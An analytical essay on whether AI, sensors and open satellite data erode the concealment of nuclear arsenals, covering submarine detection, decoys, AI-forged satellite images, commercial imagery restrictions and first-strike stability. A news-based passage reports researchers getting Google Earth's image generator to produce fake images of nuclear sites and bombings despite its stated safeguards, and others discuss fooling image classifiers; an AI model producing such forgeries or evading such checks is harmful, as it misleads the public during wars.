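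AI could help find submarines by picking faint signals out of the noise. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) reviews the technologies expected to make the oceans transparent and concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and that the gains are incremental. It finds no meaningful near-term threat from quantum or space-based sensors. In the example above, the search would still take about 20 months if software doubled the hunter's hearing range.

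Active sonar, which sends out pulses and listens for echoes, works against quiet submarines. But a submarine can usually hear the pulses from much farther away than the sonar can detect it, which gives the submarine a chance to avoid detection. This matters less to a navy guarding its own waters, because it doesn't need to hide.

Private companies now sell seabed sensors that once required secret military technology. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says such sensors are common around narrow passages, but he doubts that new sonar alone will make the oceans transparent. A private group could buy some of these sensors, but laying a line of them across a strait that a foreign navy patrols would take a state.

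**Wakes.** A moving submarine leaves a wake that can reach the surface some distance behind it and change how the surface reflects radar. The United States and the Soviet Union studied this effect intensively from the 1970s onwards. In more recent Chinese simulations, the chance of detection fell sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, or when the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep. Stefanick knows of no evidence that radar satellites can reliably find them in the open ocean.

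**Lasers.** A laser can penetrate some way below the sea surface but not through thick cloud, which covers 50 to 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Stefanick estimates that a satellite moving at 7 kilometres a second would need about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a hull 10 metres wide three times. At one joule per pulse, the laser would need about 2 kilowatts, a fifth of the minimum power of a laser weapon. Any other object of that width would cause a false alarm.

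**Magnetism.** A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and current sensors can detect this at about 1 kilometre. Some developers claim a range of 6 kilometres for quantum sensors. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor that reaches 6 kilometres must be 216 times as sensitive as one that reaches 1 kilometre. Even 6 kilometres is tiny compared with an ocean, but it could be useful in a strait.

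**Underwater drones.** Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, expects AI to let swarms of cheap drones search near ports and narrow passages, and Horowitz and colleagues raise the possibility of drones that shadow missile submarines. Autonomy will probably improve quickly, but batteries and communication are harder problems. Russia's Surrogat-W drone has an advertised range of about 1,400 kilometres, which it would cover in about six days at 10 kilometres an hour. A drone that only listens can measure the direction of a sound but not its distance, so several drones must compare readings to locate a submarine, and their messages may reveal their presence.

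### How the United States tracked Soviet forces

The best argument against relying on these limits is that American forces followed Soviet missile submarines for years while many outside experts thought this was impossible (Long and Green, 2015, *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*).

Early Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. American microphones on the seabed there picked up sound carried by a layer of deep water, where it bends back and forth and can travel hundreds of miles. The microphones located submarines only roughly, but well enough to direct quiet attack submarines and aircraft towards them. Some attack submarines then followed their targets for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with the Soviet ones they were trailing at least three times.

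In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced longer-range missiles that let its submarines stay near home, where the navy could protect them and shallow water disrupted long-distance listening. The United States responded with temporary seabed sensors, ships that towed long sonar arrays, and attack submarines that could pick up a target as it left port. It also allegedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, gaining information on patrol timing, tactics and maintenance. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

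The evidence on mobile missiles is thinner. In 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent effort to target them. According to the official history of the National Security Agency (NSA), the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. Launchers travelled with command, fuel and security vehicles, whose radio messages the Americans could try to intercept. A Russian officer, citing Western press reports, wrote that such intercepts had revealed the locations of rail-mobile missiles. But the NSA has blacked out the two pages of its history that describe its contribution, and a stealth drone meant to watch the launchers never entered service because the government cancelled it.

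Long and Green's evidence shows that a state can lose the concealment it depends on without knowing how much it has lost. They do not claim that an American first strike would have succeeded. Destroying three-quarters of the mobile missiles would have left the other quarter to retaliate. A private analyst could have reproduced almost none of the methods they describe, which were secret microphones, submarines, cable taps and codebreaking.

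Such tracking would be harder today. The United States had 96 nuclear-powered attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and Russian submarines have become much quieter. China's are probably noisier, but a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough to be found with high certainty once a crisis began. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, presumably because neither crew had detected the other in time.

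Stefanick thinks new technology will help the defender more than the hunter, because sensors and drones are easier to run near home. If the defender's sensors are three times as likely per hour to find the hunter as the hunter is to find the missile submarine, the defender succeeds first 75 percent of the time. Such an advantage seems plausible in Russian and Chinese home waters, but it depends on how well their navies maintain and use the equipment.

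### What a departure time is worth

Spotting a submarine as it leaves port drastically shrinks the area to search, as Kallenborn argues, but only briefly. The table assumes that the submarine travels at 10 kilometres an hour and that half of the circle around its port is sea. The last column shows how long the hunter in the earlier example would need to sweep the sea half once, even if the submarine stopped when the sweep began.

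| Time since departure | Farthest distance | Sea to search | One sweep by one hunter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 10 km | 160 km² | Under 2 hours |
| 1 day | 240 km | 90,000 km² | 38 days |
| 3 days | 720 km | 810,000 km² | 11 months |
| 1 week | 1,680 km | 4.4 million km² | 5 years |

The two Gadzhiyevo images were taken three days apart, and a gap in the runners' fitness-app activity would have taken about a week to become convincing evidence of a departure. By then, knowing that the submarine had left would barely have narrowed the search for a hunter who already expected it to stay within a particular million square kilometres. About 20 minutes after departure, the area the submarine could have reached starts growing faster than one hunter can search it. Knowing the departure time therefore mainly helps a hunter already waiting outside the port, who could probably detect the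 departure without satellite images or fitness-app data.

Years of departure times might be more useful than a single departure time. They could reveal how long patrols usually last and when submarines go in for repairs, some of the same information the Americans reportedly got from Soviet cables. A navy with few attack submarines could then choose which weeks to wait outside a port. But the United States, Russia and China can watch each other's ports with their own satellites, so public records would add little to what they know. A navy without such satellites could learn more, but it would still need a submarine quiet enough to wait near a defended port and follow its target out to sea.

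## Decoys, fake images and withheld data

The argument's fifth premise is that a state can't cheaply hide its launchers or bases again once open data has exposed them. Its options include putting out decoys and covers, spreading false images, and persuading satellite companies to withhold real ones. How well these methods work depends heavily on whether the searcher is a journalist or a rival state with its own satellites.

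### Dummies, paint and tents

Russia and Ukraine have both used inflatable and wooden tanks to fool sensors, and Russia has painted exact silhouettes of its bombers on runways, according to Scientific American. Paint is very cheap, but it fools only optical cameras. A painted bomber casts no shadow and looks like bare runway on radar. An inflatable tank casts a shadow, and its makers can add radar-reflecting material, so it is more likely to fool a camera and radar at the same time.

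Decoys make each sighting less informative, though the real launchers remain as visible as before. If a state puts out three decoys for every launcher and a sensor can't tell them apart, the odds that any one object is real are 1 to 3, and a second look with the same sensor won't improve them. If the object passes a better test, those odds are multiplied by the ratio of the launchers' pass rate to the decoys'. To be 90 percent sure, which means odds of 9 to 1, an analyst needs a test that real launchers pass 27 times as often as decoys do.

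The hypothetical search for 100 launchers, used earlier to explain fusion, shows the effect on two sources. The detector found 95 percent of the launchers, and an independent source then confirmed 80 percent of the true reports and 1 percent of the false ones. The table adds 300 decoys to this search.

| Decoys | Launchers reported | Decoys reported | Other false reports | Share of reports that are launchers |
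| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76 | 0 | 10 | 88% |
| 300 that fool only the detector | 76 | 3 | 10 | 85% |
| 300 that fool both sources | 76 | 228 | 10 | 24% |

With no decoys, an attacker with 86 weapons could cover every report, including those of all 76 launchers. If decoys fool both sources, the attacker faces 314 reports, and the same 86 weapons spread at random over them would cover about 21 launchers. A second source protects against decoys only if it measures something the decoys don't copy.

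Watching for longer can reveal some decoys. A dummy that nobody drives leaves no tracks, so coherent change detection would show undisturbed ground around it. The American company HawkEye 360 has 30 satellites that locate radio transmissions and can revisit most places about once an hour. A supposed missile unit that never transmits looks suspicious, although a real crew may also keep silent. The owner can move its dummies, drive trucks around them and fit them with transmitters, but each step adds cost. Decoys should therefore work best when they appear shortly before an attack.

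The domes over China's silos hid most of what builders were doing, but they also showed analysts where to look. Such covers are useful to a state that only wants to hide whether a silo holds a missile, but not to one that wants to hide the silo's location.

Crews can also time their movements to avoid satellites, but this is getting harder. The American company Vantor has ten satellites that can return to a high-priority place 15 times a day, or about every 96 minutes, and deliver a picture in as little as 15 minutes. A job that takes three hours in the open no longer fits between passes, though crews could still do it under a tent.

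Repeatedly buying satellite images of a site can cost far more than the tent used to hide what is there. Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Blind Spots* (2026). At $200 each, 15 images a day of one site would cost about $1.1 million a year. A government might pay that for a few important sites, but most private researchers could not.

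### Does AI help the deceiver more?

In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist argues that AI may help deception more than detection. In a sympathetic review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin (2025) gives two reasons why Geist thinks more sensors won't lift the fog of war.

Data may be wrong, and an enemy may have planted some of it. To decide which reports to ignore, a searcher needs a theory of how the enemy deceives. It can't safely base that theory on the same reports, because they might be false too.

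The other reason is computational complexity, meaning how quickly the work grows as a problem gets bigger. Suppose a radar shows 20 moving dots, loses them, and later shows 20 dots again. There are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways to pair the old dots with the new ones. Algorithms can find the best pairing between two sets of dots without trying every possibility. But when there are three or more sets to match, no known method is guaranteed to find the best answer quickly in every case.

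Lin notes that the result concerns the worst possible case, and that ordinary cases may be much easier. Lin also notes that software can find an approximate answer quickly if its designers make good assumptions about the problem. These points weaken the complexity argument considerably, since tracking software doesn't need perfect answers to be useful. But an approximate answer is less useful to an attacker who must destroy nearly every launcher, and an opponent can try to make the designers' assumptions false.

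Geist's argument about how the hider will respond seems stronger. A state knows its own launchers better than its enemy does, and it can test countermeasures against simulated attacks. The attacker has to plan without knowing them. Lin notes that when radar exposed bombers, their crews jammed it, dropped reflective chaff and flew low, and that when missile defences threatened ballistic missiles, their owners added multiple warheads and devices to help them get through.

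Insight Turkey's review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", deception systems that might combine AI-made pictures, false radio signals, misleading radar echoes and physical objects designed to confuse image classifiers. A classifier relies on statistical patterns that may differ from what a person notices, so it can mislabel an altered object that looks ordinary to a person. Such tricks are harder to design when the deceiver cannot examine the model, and the model's owner can retrain it. Geist expects states to protect their arsenals by confusing their opponents' view of them. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises this as a way for nuclear deterrence to hold.

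Press is not persuaded. He accepts that people could fool early AI models, but says that machine learning is best at finding faint patterns in noise. He expects hiding to get harder as models improve and train on more recordings of submarines and launchers. He also objects to judging sensors one at a time, because a state uses many together and spends peacetime learning its opponent's routines. He adds that even those who doubt AI's powers concede that commanders will be less confident that their own forces can survive.

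Press's case is strongest for forces that behave in war much as they do in peace. More recordings of ordinary patrols would help far less against a disguise the owner has saved for war, an objection Loss raised about mobile launchers. Neither Press nor Lin cites a test that measured modern detectors against modern decoys, so the question remains open.

Deception will probably restore concealment more reliably against private analysts and poorer governments, which rely on open sources, than against the United States, which also has secret ones. A state can buy a commercial image of its own decoy and check whether widely available software classifies it as a launcher. It can't run the same test with an American spy satellite or a classified model.

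Even if Geist is right about the technology, Press's point about confidence still matters. Dummy launchers leave an attacker unsure how many of the launchers on its list are real, but their owner can't be certain that they are fooling the attacker.

### Fake damage at a base in Bahrain

Forging a satellite image is easier than building a dummy. In March 2026 the Tehran Times, a daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted before-and-after pictures of what it said was an American radar in Qatar that had been "completely destroyed". *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that researchers found someone had used AI to alter a 2025 Google Earth image of an American base in Bahrain. One clue was a row of cars parked in identical positions in the genuine and altered images.

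Chopra says the fake drew millions of views. anlen and Gregory (2026), in *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen*, say it reached hundreds of thousands of people before BBC Verify and other investigators exposed it. The Bahrain base had been damaged, but not in the way the picture showed. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, points out that the real damage did not make the fabricated image authentic. A reader who learned that the picture was fake might also have wrongly concluded that the base was unharmed.

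Another fake image drew on the real use of painted decoys. It supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had bombed a painted silhouette of an aircraft in Iran while the real aircraft were elsewhere. The coordinates printed on the image were gibberish, and AFP, Chopra's news agency, found an invisible Google watermark in it.

Doctored images exaggerating the damage that each side had done also circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so a false picture of a burning air base could be dangerous if a leader believed it or felt public pressure to respond. But either government could find out whether its own base was burning without relying on images posted online.

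### Google Earth's image generator

On 30 July 2026 Google added an AI image generator to Google Earth. Users could zoom in on a place and describe a scene, and the software would draw it onto the satellite view. Google's examples included a planned house and Pompeii before the eruption.

Researchers quickly found more worrying uses for Google's tool, although Google had said that it prevented users from creating images on harmful topics. In NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), open-source researcher Henk van Ess said that he had asked for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a bombed hospital in Gaza, and that the tool blocked none of his requests. NPR's reporters made an image of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite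 Imagery* (2026), a nuclear analyst added a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one.

Google withdrew the feature on 31 July while it worked on "stronger guardrails". According to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*, the company said the generated pictures all carried watermarks and had never appeared to other users in the main Google Earth view. But anyone could take a screenshot of a generated scene and post it elsewhere.

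The episode changed how much effort it takes to fake a satellite image more than it changed what forgers can do. The Bahrain forger had already combined a Google Earth picture with AI, and people have altered satellite images by hand for much longer. In 2014 Russian state television showed a fabricated image of a fighter jet firing at Malaysia Airlines flight MH17.

The Federation of American Scientists doubts that fake satellite images alone would start a war or affect targeting, and worries more about panic and confusion. It also suggests that a government could press a map provider to edit images of a new missile silo so that it no longer looked suspicious. The edited images would not fool another country's military intelligence, but they might fool analysts who use Google Earth as a reference.

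### Ways to check an image

Governments and companies have altered maps to hide military sites, often clumsily. The Russian company Yandex blurred more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey, and the blurring revealed exactly where they were. According to a Finnish report that Strick discusses, a Russian military site near St Petersburg appeared on Yandex Maps under copied squares of forest, but other providers' images showed the buildings.

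Comparing images from different providers works well for detecting altered images of buildings, because someone has usually photographed the buildings before and will do so again. In 2013 Kristensen reported that a commercial aerial image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands showed trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons storage area. To hide a new silo field by altering images, a state would have to control every provider or persuade them all to make matching changes. Comparison is much less useful for a launcher that was on a road for ten minutes, because there may be only one picture.

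Google's AI tools add an invisible watermark called SynthID to the pictures they make. A picture with the mark almost certainly involved Google's AI, but one without it may still be fake, because the forger may have used another tool or removed the mark. anlen and Gregory warn that people crop, compress and screenshot images within minutes of posting. The mark can survive circulation, though, since AFP found it on a picture that was already on several platforms.

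According to anlen and Gregory, developers built most detection software to find manipulated faces, not false craters or smoke. The two also found people using technical-looking analyses to dismiss genuine pictures from the 2026 war as AI-generated.

A record of where an image came from is stronger evidence. An analyst can ask which satellite took it and when, get the original file from the company, and check whether the satellite was overhead at that time. A company can also sign its files cryptographically so that analysts can detect later changes. But an unaltered photograph of an inflatable tank would pass all these checks. The checks also depend on the company's honesty and willingness to release the original.

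### How American companies came to withhold images

On 6 March 2026, a week into the war with Iran, Planet imposed a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones, according to CJR. Five days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases to the area covered.

On 4 April Planet told customers it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the American government had asked all satellite image providers to do the same. Planet called its new policy "managed access" and said it would release some pictures case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Vantor also limited access, but said it was following its own long-standing policies and had received no explicit request.

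The restrictions have changed over time. In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored access to Middle East images. But by November, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where American forces are not officially stationed. The restrictions were still in force in early December.

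The American government can legally restrict satellite images, but it did not formally use this power in the spring. Since 1992 every American operator of a commercial imaging satellite has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The licence lets the government order a company to withhold images on national security grounds, which is known as "shutter control". Because the order goes to a satellite company rather than a newspaper, it largely avoids the constitutional protections for the press.

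CJR reported in May that the government had never formally invoked shutter control. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. That would be much harder now that companies sell images from hundreds of satellites. In a 2020 update, the government narrowed its powers, partly because foreign satellites could produce much of the same data, and promised to limit any restriction to the smallest area and shortest time necessary.

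An informal request seems to avoid that test, and companies have good reason to agree to one. In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), the open-source researcher Ollie Ballinger says the American government is these companies' biggest customer. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts. Such a plan could turn their dependence on government business into a more formal means of control.

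In July the European Union also agreed to an American request to delay images of the Gulf and the approaches to the Strait of Hormuz by 24 hours, according to *أوروبا توافق على طلب أمريكا تأخير نشر صور أقمار صناعية تغطي الخليج* (2026), from the Egyptian outlet فيتو. The images come from Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation program, which includes the Sentinel satellites and normally publishes its data freely.

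### What withholding achieves

Delaying the release of images protects some targets more than others. Withholding new images doesn't hide a barracks that already appears in old ones. But a ship travelling at 30 knots can cover about 1,300 kilometres in 24 hours, so Europe's one-day delay removes most of an image's value for targeting ships at sea and still lets researchers see it the next day. Aircraft and air-defence batteries may stay in one place for days, so a longer delay is easier to justify for images of them.

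Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that two weeks was enough to solve the targeting problem. He suspected the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing discoveries, such as the deaths of schoolgirls and American soldiers. A longer hold can still have a military purpose, because an attacker can use later images to see which buildings it missed. But Iran had its own satellite images of the damage and published them.

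CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. Iran had bought a satellite and had reportedly received targeting data from Russia and images from China. MizarVision was also posting labelled pictures publicly. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the American government's Office of Space Commerce, also said in NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) that China could easily supply images of the same places.

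Suppose that each day Iran has an 80 percent chance of getting a fresh image of a base from its own satellite, Russia or China, and an independent 50 percent chance of getting one from American companies. Withholding the American images lowers Iran's overall chance from 90 to 80 percent. For a newspaper that relies on American companies, the chance falls from 50 percent to zero. These numbers are invented, but the newspaper loses more under any similar assumptions. The security gain would be larger against an armed group with no satellites and no government willing to share images.

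Restrictions may also encourage other countries to buy elsewhere or build their own satellites, which would leave Washington with less control in the next war. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, notes that the United Arab Emirates now has five fully operational radar satellites with 25-centimetre resolution, and that Pakistan launched five imaging satellites in 16 months. The 2026 restrictions can't have caused either program, since both began earlier, but they make such spending easier to defend. Kelevitch adds that the new owners still depend on foreign suppliers. A Finnish company helped make the Emirati satellites, and China launched the Pakistani ones.

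### What journalists and aid groups lose

The strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed 175 people, is the clearest example of what public images can reveal. The Pentagon initially disputed American responsibility. Just before Planet's delays took effect, reporters used commercial satellite images to show that the United States had probably carried out the strike. By early April news organisations were reporting that a military investigation had found the United States responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). The defense secretary later told Congress that the investigation was continuing.

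Strick told CJR that the blackout removed independent evidence in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people are still arguing about what happened. So even a 14-day delay would hurt reporting, though it would leave a record for later investigators. An indefinite hold may prevent them from ever seeing that record.

Some substitutes remain. Reporters have bought images from Airbus and other foreign suppliers, and Bellingcat has used free European radar data to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. Al-Monitor's *Likely oil slicks in Strait of Hormuz after US tanker strikes* (2026) reports that free Copernicus images showed probable oil slicks in September. One image was taken on the same day it was analysed, so Europe's 24-hour delay either no longer applied or did not cover that area.

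Free images are much less useful for single buildings. A house 10 metres square fills one pixel in the sharpest Sentinel-2 images and 400 pixels in an image with 50-centimetre pixels. According to Abdel-Ghani's summary of Ballinger's video, the restrictions make it harder to identify the buildings destroyed by bombs in Gaza and the weapons used. They also hinder efforts to assess the needs of displaced people, check whether camps are safe and monitor Iran's nuclear program.

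Missing images also make forgeries harder to expose. Vantor used its own satellite images to show that pictures spreading online of a burning passenger terminal at Niamey airport in Niger were fake. Washington Post reporters had no recent Planet images when they checked Iran's pictures of damaged American bases. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that newer Planet images would have let them measure the damage more precisely and be fully confident that Iran's pictures were genuine.

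## Whether vulnerable arsenals make nuclear war more likely

If AI makes nuclear weapons harder to hide, war becomes more likely only if an adversary is tempted to attack the exposed weapons or their owner reacts to the threat in a way that creates new dangers. There is much more historical evidence of dangerous reactions than of disarming attacks.

### Lieber and Press's argument

Lieber and Press have made the best-known case that the temptation to attack is growing. They argue that deterrence needs weapons that can survive an attack, but that accurate missiles are undermining hardening, better sensors are undermining concealment, and arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War, leaving an attacker fewer targets. They conclude that disarming strikes are becoming conceivable again, especially against countries much poorer than the attacker.

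The strongest evidence that arsenals have become more vulnerable concerns missile accuracy. According to Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, the best American land-based warhead had a 54 percent chance of destroying a Soviet silo in 1985. Firing two at each of 200 silos would have left about 42 intact (200 × 0.46²). By 2018, they put the chance at roughly 75 percent for a land-based warhead and 80 percent for the best submarine-launched one, and calculated that a comparable strike could destroy all 200 silos.

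Accuracy alone would not let an attacker destroy every silo. If each warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, firing two independent warheads at each of 200 silos would still leave about eight. The attacker would have to fire more warheads or quickly replace missiles that failed. Warheads must arrive 3 to 5 seconds apart to avoid one another's blast, and dust from the first explosion can destroy those that arrive more than 6 to 8 seconds after it. Planners therefore used to think that a third warhead added little. Lieber and Press answer that accurate warheads rarely miss, so the dust mostly protects silos that are already destroyed. With four warheads per silo, fewer than one of the 200 would survive on average. Firing four at each of China's roughly 320 silos would take about 1,280 warheads.

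Accuracy also lets an attacker use less powerful warheads. The distance at which an explosion destroys a silo grows with the cube root of its power, so a warhead that lands half as far from the silo needs only an eighth of the power. Press adds that accurate warheads can explode high enough above a silo to cause little fallout. A leader might be more willing to consider such an attack than one that would kill millions of people downwind.

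The argument about sensors is weaker. Lieber and Press concede that mobile forces are still hard to find, and that their calculations show trends better than they show how vulnerable any particular arsenal is. In a 2018 exchange of letters, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald objected that Lieber and Press had listed improvements that help the searcher without comparing them with improvements that help the hider. Carr and MacDonald also thought accuracy mattered little strategically because only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in silos. China's new silos have since weakened this objection.

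### The objection about submarines

Submarines are the hardest case for Lieber and Press. In the exchange *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas argued that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. Lieber and Press had relied partly on American successes against Soviet submarines, and assumed that better listening and data processing would help again. Snyder and Pelopidas replied that physics limits such progress. A proper assessment would start with the greatest distance at which anyone could hear an American submarine. The exact noise level is secret, but they cite a 1980s estimate of 90 to 110 decibels for the Ohio class.

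Saperstein had made a similar objection in the 2018 letters. Lieber and Press replied that submarines were not inherently safe, because the United States had at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. They added that new American submarines would have to evade whatever sensors Russia and China developed over the next 30 to 40 years, and that Russian and Chinese submarines faced an even harder task.

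That answer is more convincing about Russia and China than about the United States. Evidence that noisy Soviet submarines were vulnerable doesn't establish how far away anyone could hear a quiet American one. The most recent detailed study also supports the objectors, since Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. But that finding applies only to countries with a missile submarine on patrol.

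### The chance of destroying every weapon

If an attacker destroys each of *N* weapons independently with probability *q*, the chance that none survives is *q*<sup>*N*</sup>. Here *N* counts separate targets, so a submarine counts once however many warheads it carries.

| Weapons | Chance that none survives if *q* = 95% | If *q* = 99% | If *q* = 99.9% | *q* needed for a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
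| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% | 98.95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 300 | under 0.001% | 5% | 74% | 99.96% |

Lieber and Press think further cuts in nuclear weapons could be dangerous, because an attacker with a 36 percent chance of destroying all 20 weapons in a small arsenal would have almost no chance of destroying all 100 in a larger one.

In reality the results would not be independent. Suppose that half the time the attacker's intelligence is excellent and *q* is 99.9 percent, while the other half the owner has changed its routine and *q* is 90.1 percent. The average is still 95 percent, but the chance of destroying all 100 weapons rises from 0.6 percent to about 45 percent. When errors are correlated like this, complete success becomes more likely, but so do bad failures. When the owner has changed its routine, about ten weapons survive, twice the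 overall average. If the attacker can't tell whether the routine has changed, it faces roughly even odds of near-total success or heavy retaliation.

A country can best protect itself against a weakness shared by all its weapons of one kind by having several kinds. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because an enemy breakthrough could turn a country's safest weapons into its most vulnerable ones without the country noticing. If there is a 5 percent chance of such a breakthrough, a country that relies entirely on submarines has a 5 percent chance of losing its whole deterrent. If it also has mobile missiles, and defeating them would take an independent breakthrough with the same odds, the chance of losing both falls to 0.25 percent. But small nuclear powers are the least able to afford a second kind of force.

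Missile defences also matter, because they can stop a few surviving missiles much more reliably than many. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of stopping a missile. If five single-warhead missiles survived a first strike, firing eight interceptors at each would stop all five about 99 percent of the time, assuming there are no decoys and each interceptor's result is independent of the others. If 50 survived, the interceptors would stop about 24 on average, and about 26 would get through.

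### How much retaliation is enough

In the earlier example, an attacker can destroy each of 20 weapons with 95 percent probability. The attacker has a 36 percent chance of escaping retaliation, a 38 percent chance of facing one surviving weapon and a 26 percent chance of facing more. Optimists about deterrence, among whom Press counts Avery Goldstein, Kenneth Waltz and McGeorge Bundy, would expect that risk to be enough to deter the attacker. But even if it is, the owner may well find a 36 percent chance of losing every weapon intolerable.

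The optimists' view is part of the theory of the nuclear revolution. Avey (2023) summarises the theory as holding that nuclear weapons make military victory between nuclear powers impossible, so states are more secure and arms racing is pointless. The superpowers did not behave as though they believed this. *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham et al., 2021) discusses Brendan Green's study of American decisions from 1969 to 1979, when both sides already had large arsenals and kept competing. Green argues that leaders thought the stalemate was fragile and saw real benefits in having an advantage. Charles Glaser, one of the theory's defenders, replies that the balance was less delicate than Green claims and that Green underestimates the influence of the armed forces.

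Fiona Cunningham, another contributor, points out that Green's book leaves unresolved why this competition didn't lead to war. Green's evidence supports the claim that vulnerability, or fear of it, leads to arms racing, but doesn't show that vulnerability leads to attack.

A related dispute is whether a strike is worthwhile if it would destroy most of an arsenal but not all of it. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that most academics consider such strikes pointless, because even 10 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. American governments have long disagreed, reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If leaders accept that reasoning, better information can help an attacker even when it is far from complete.

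The historical record supports the optimists, who doubt that vulnerable arsenals make nuclear war more likely. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that it has always been doubtful whether small arsenals could survive an attack, and that stronger enemies have considered destroying them in crises. None of those crises ended in a disarming strike. Ludvik attributes this mainly to the fear of conventional retaliation, but also to alliances, norms and geography. The United States also refrained from attacking the Soviet Union when no other country had nuclear weapons.

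But there have been few such crises. If there had been ten, each with a one-in-ten chance of a strike, there would still have been about a 35 percent chance of no strike in any of them. Leaders who expected an enemy to fire within the hour would also face a different choice from leaders considering an attack in peacetime, because they might think they would be hit whether or not they struck first.

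### What frightened states do

Owners can react to vulnerability long before anyone attacks. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, describes several precautions, each with its own danger.

| Precaution | How it protects the force | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build more weapons | More survive an attack | Rivals build more too |
| Prepare to launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attack arrives | A false alarm starts a war |
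| Disperse launchers early | The enemy no longer knows where they are | The enemy thinks an attack is coming |
| Delegate launch authority | Killing the leaders doesn't prevent retaliation | An officer fires without permission |

States that disperse their nuclear weapons for safety tend to delegate the ability to launch them too, because dispersal alone isn't enough to protect the force. If only the president can order the scattered launchers to fire, an enemy can still disable the force by killing the president or cutting communications.

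Command systems may be more exposed than the weapons themselves. Press estimates that even the United States has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of targets associated with its missiles, submarines and bombers. An attacker need not destroy every command site, because delaying the response could give it time to hit the weapons. American forces usually begin a conventional war by bombing radars, communications and headquarters. If the enemy uses the same systems to control nuclear weapons, it could mistake a conventional air campaign for the start of a disarming strike.

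The danger of launch on warning is well documented. In *Comments on “The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability”* (2017), the physicist Frank von Hippel lists American false alarms caused by a training tape and a faulty computer chip. In 1983 a Soviet system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles, and in 1995 Russian operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for an American missile. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, but one fired from the North Atlantic could reach Moscow in about 10.

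Von Hippel worries that even talking about a successful first strike makes such alarms more dangerous. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and never misses a real attack. If leaders think the chance of an attack that day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 0.1 percent chance of being real. If they have come to believe the daily chance is one in 1,000, the same alarm has about a 50 percent chance of being real, which gives them a much stronger reason to fire.

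Von Hippel's best historical example is from 1961, when the Kennedy administration told Moscow during the Berlin crisis that new American satellites had shown how far behind the Soviet Union was in long-range missiles. Citing Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, von Hippel says this drove Khrushchev to send shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, so exposure was probably only part of the reason. Still, the case shows that revealing a weak arsenal can lead to a nuclear crisis even if no one tries to destroy it. Unlike open-source intelligence, the satellite data belonged to a government, which chose to disclose it.

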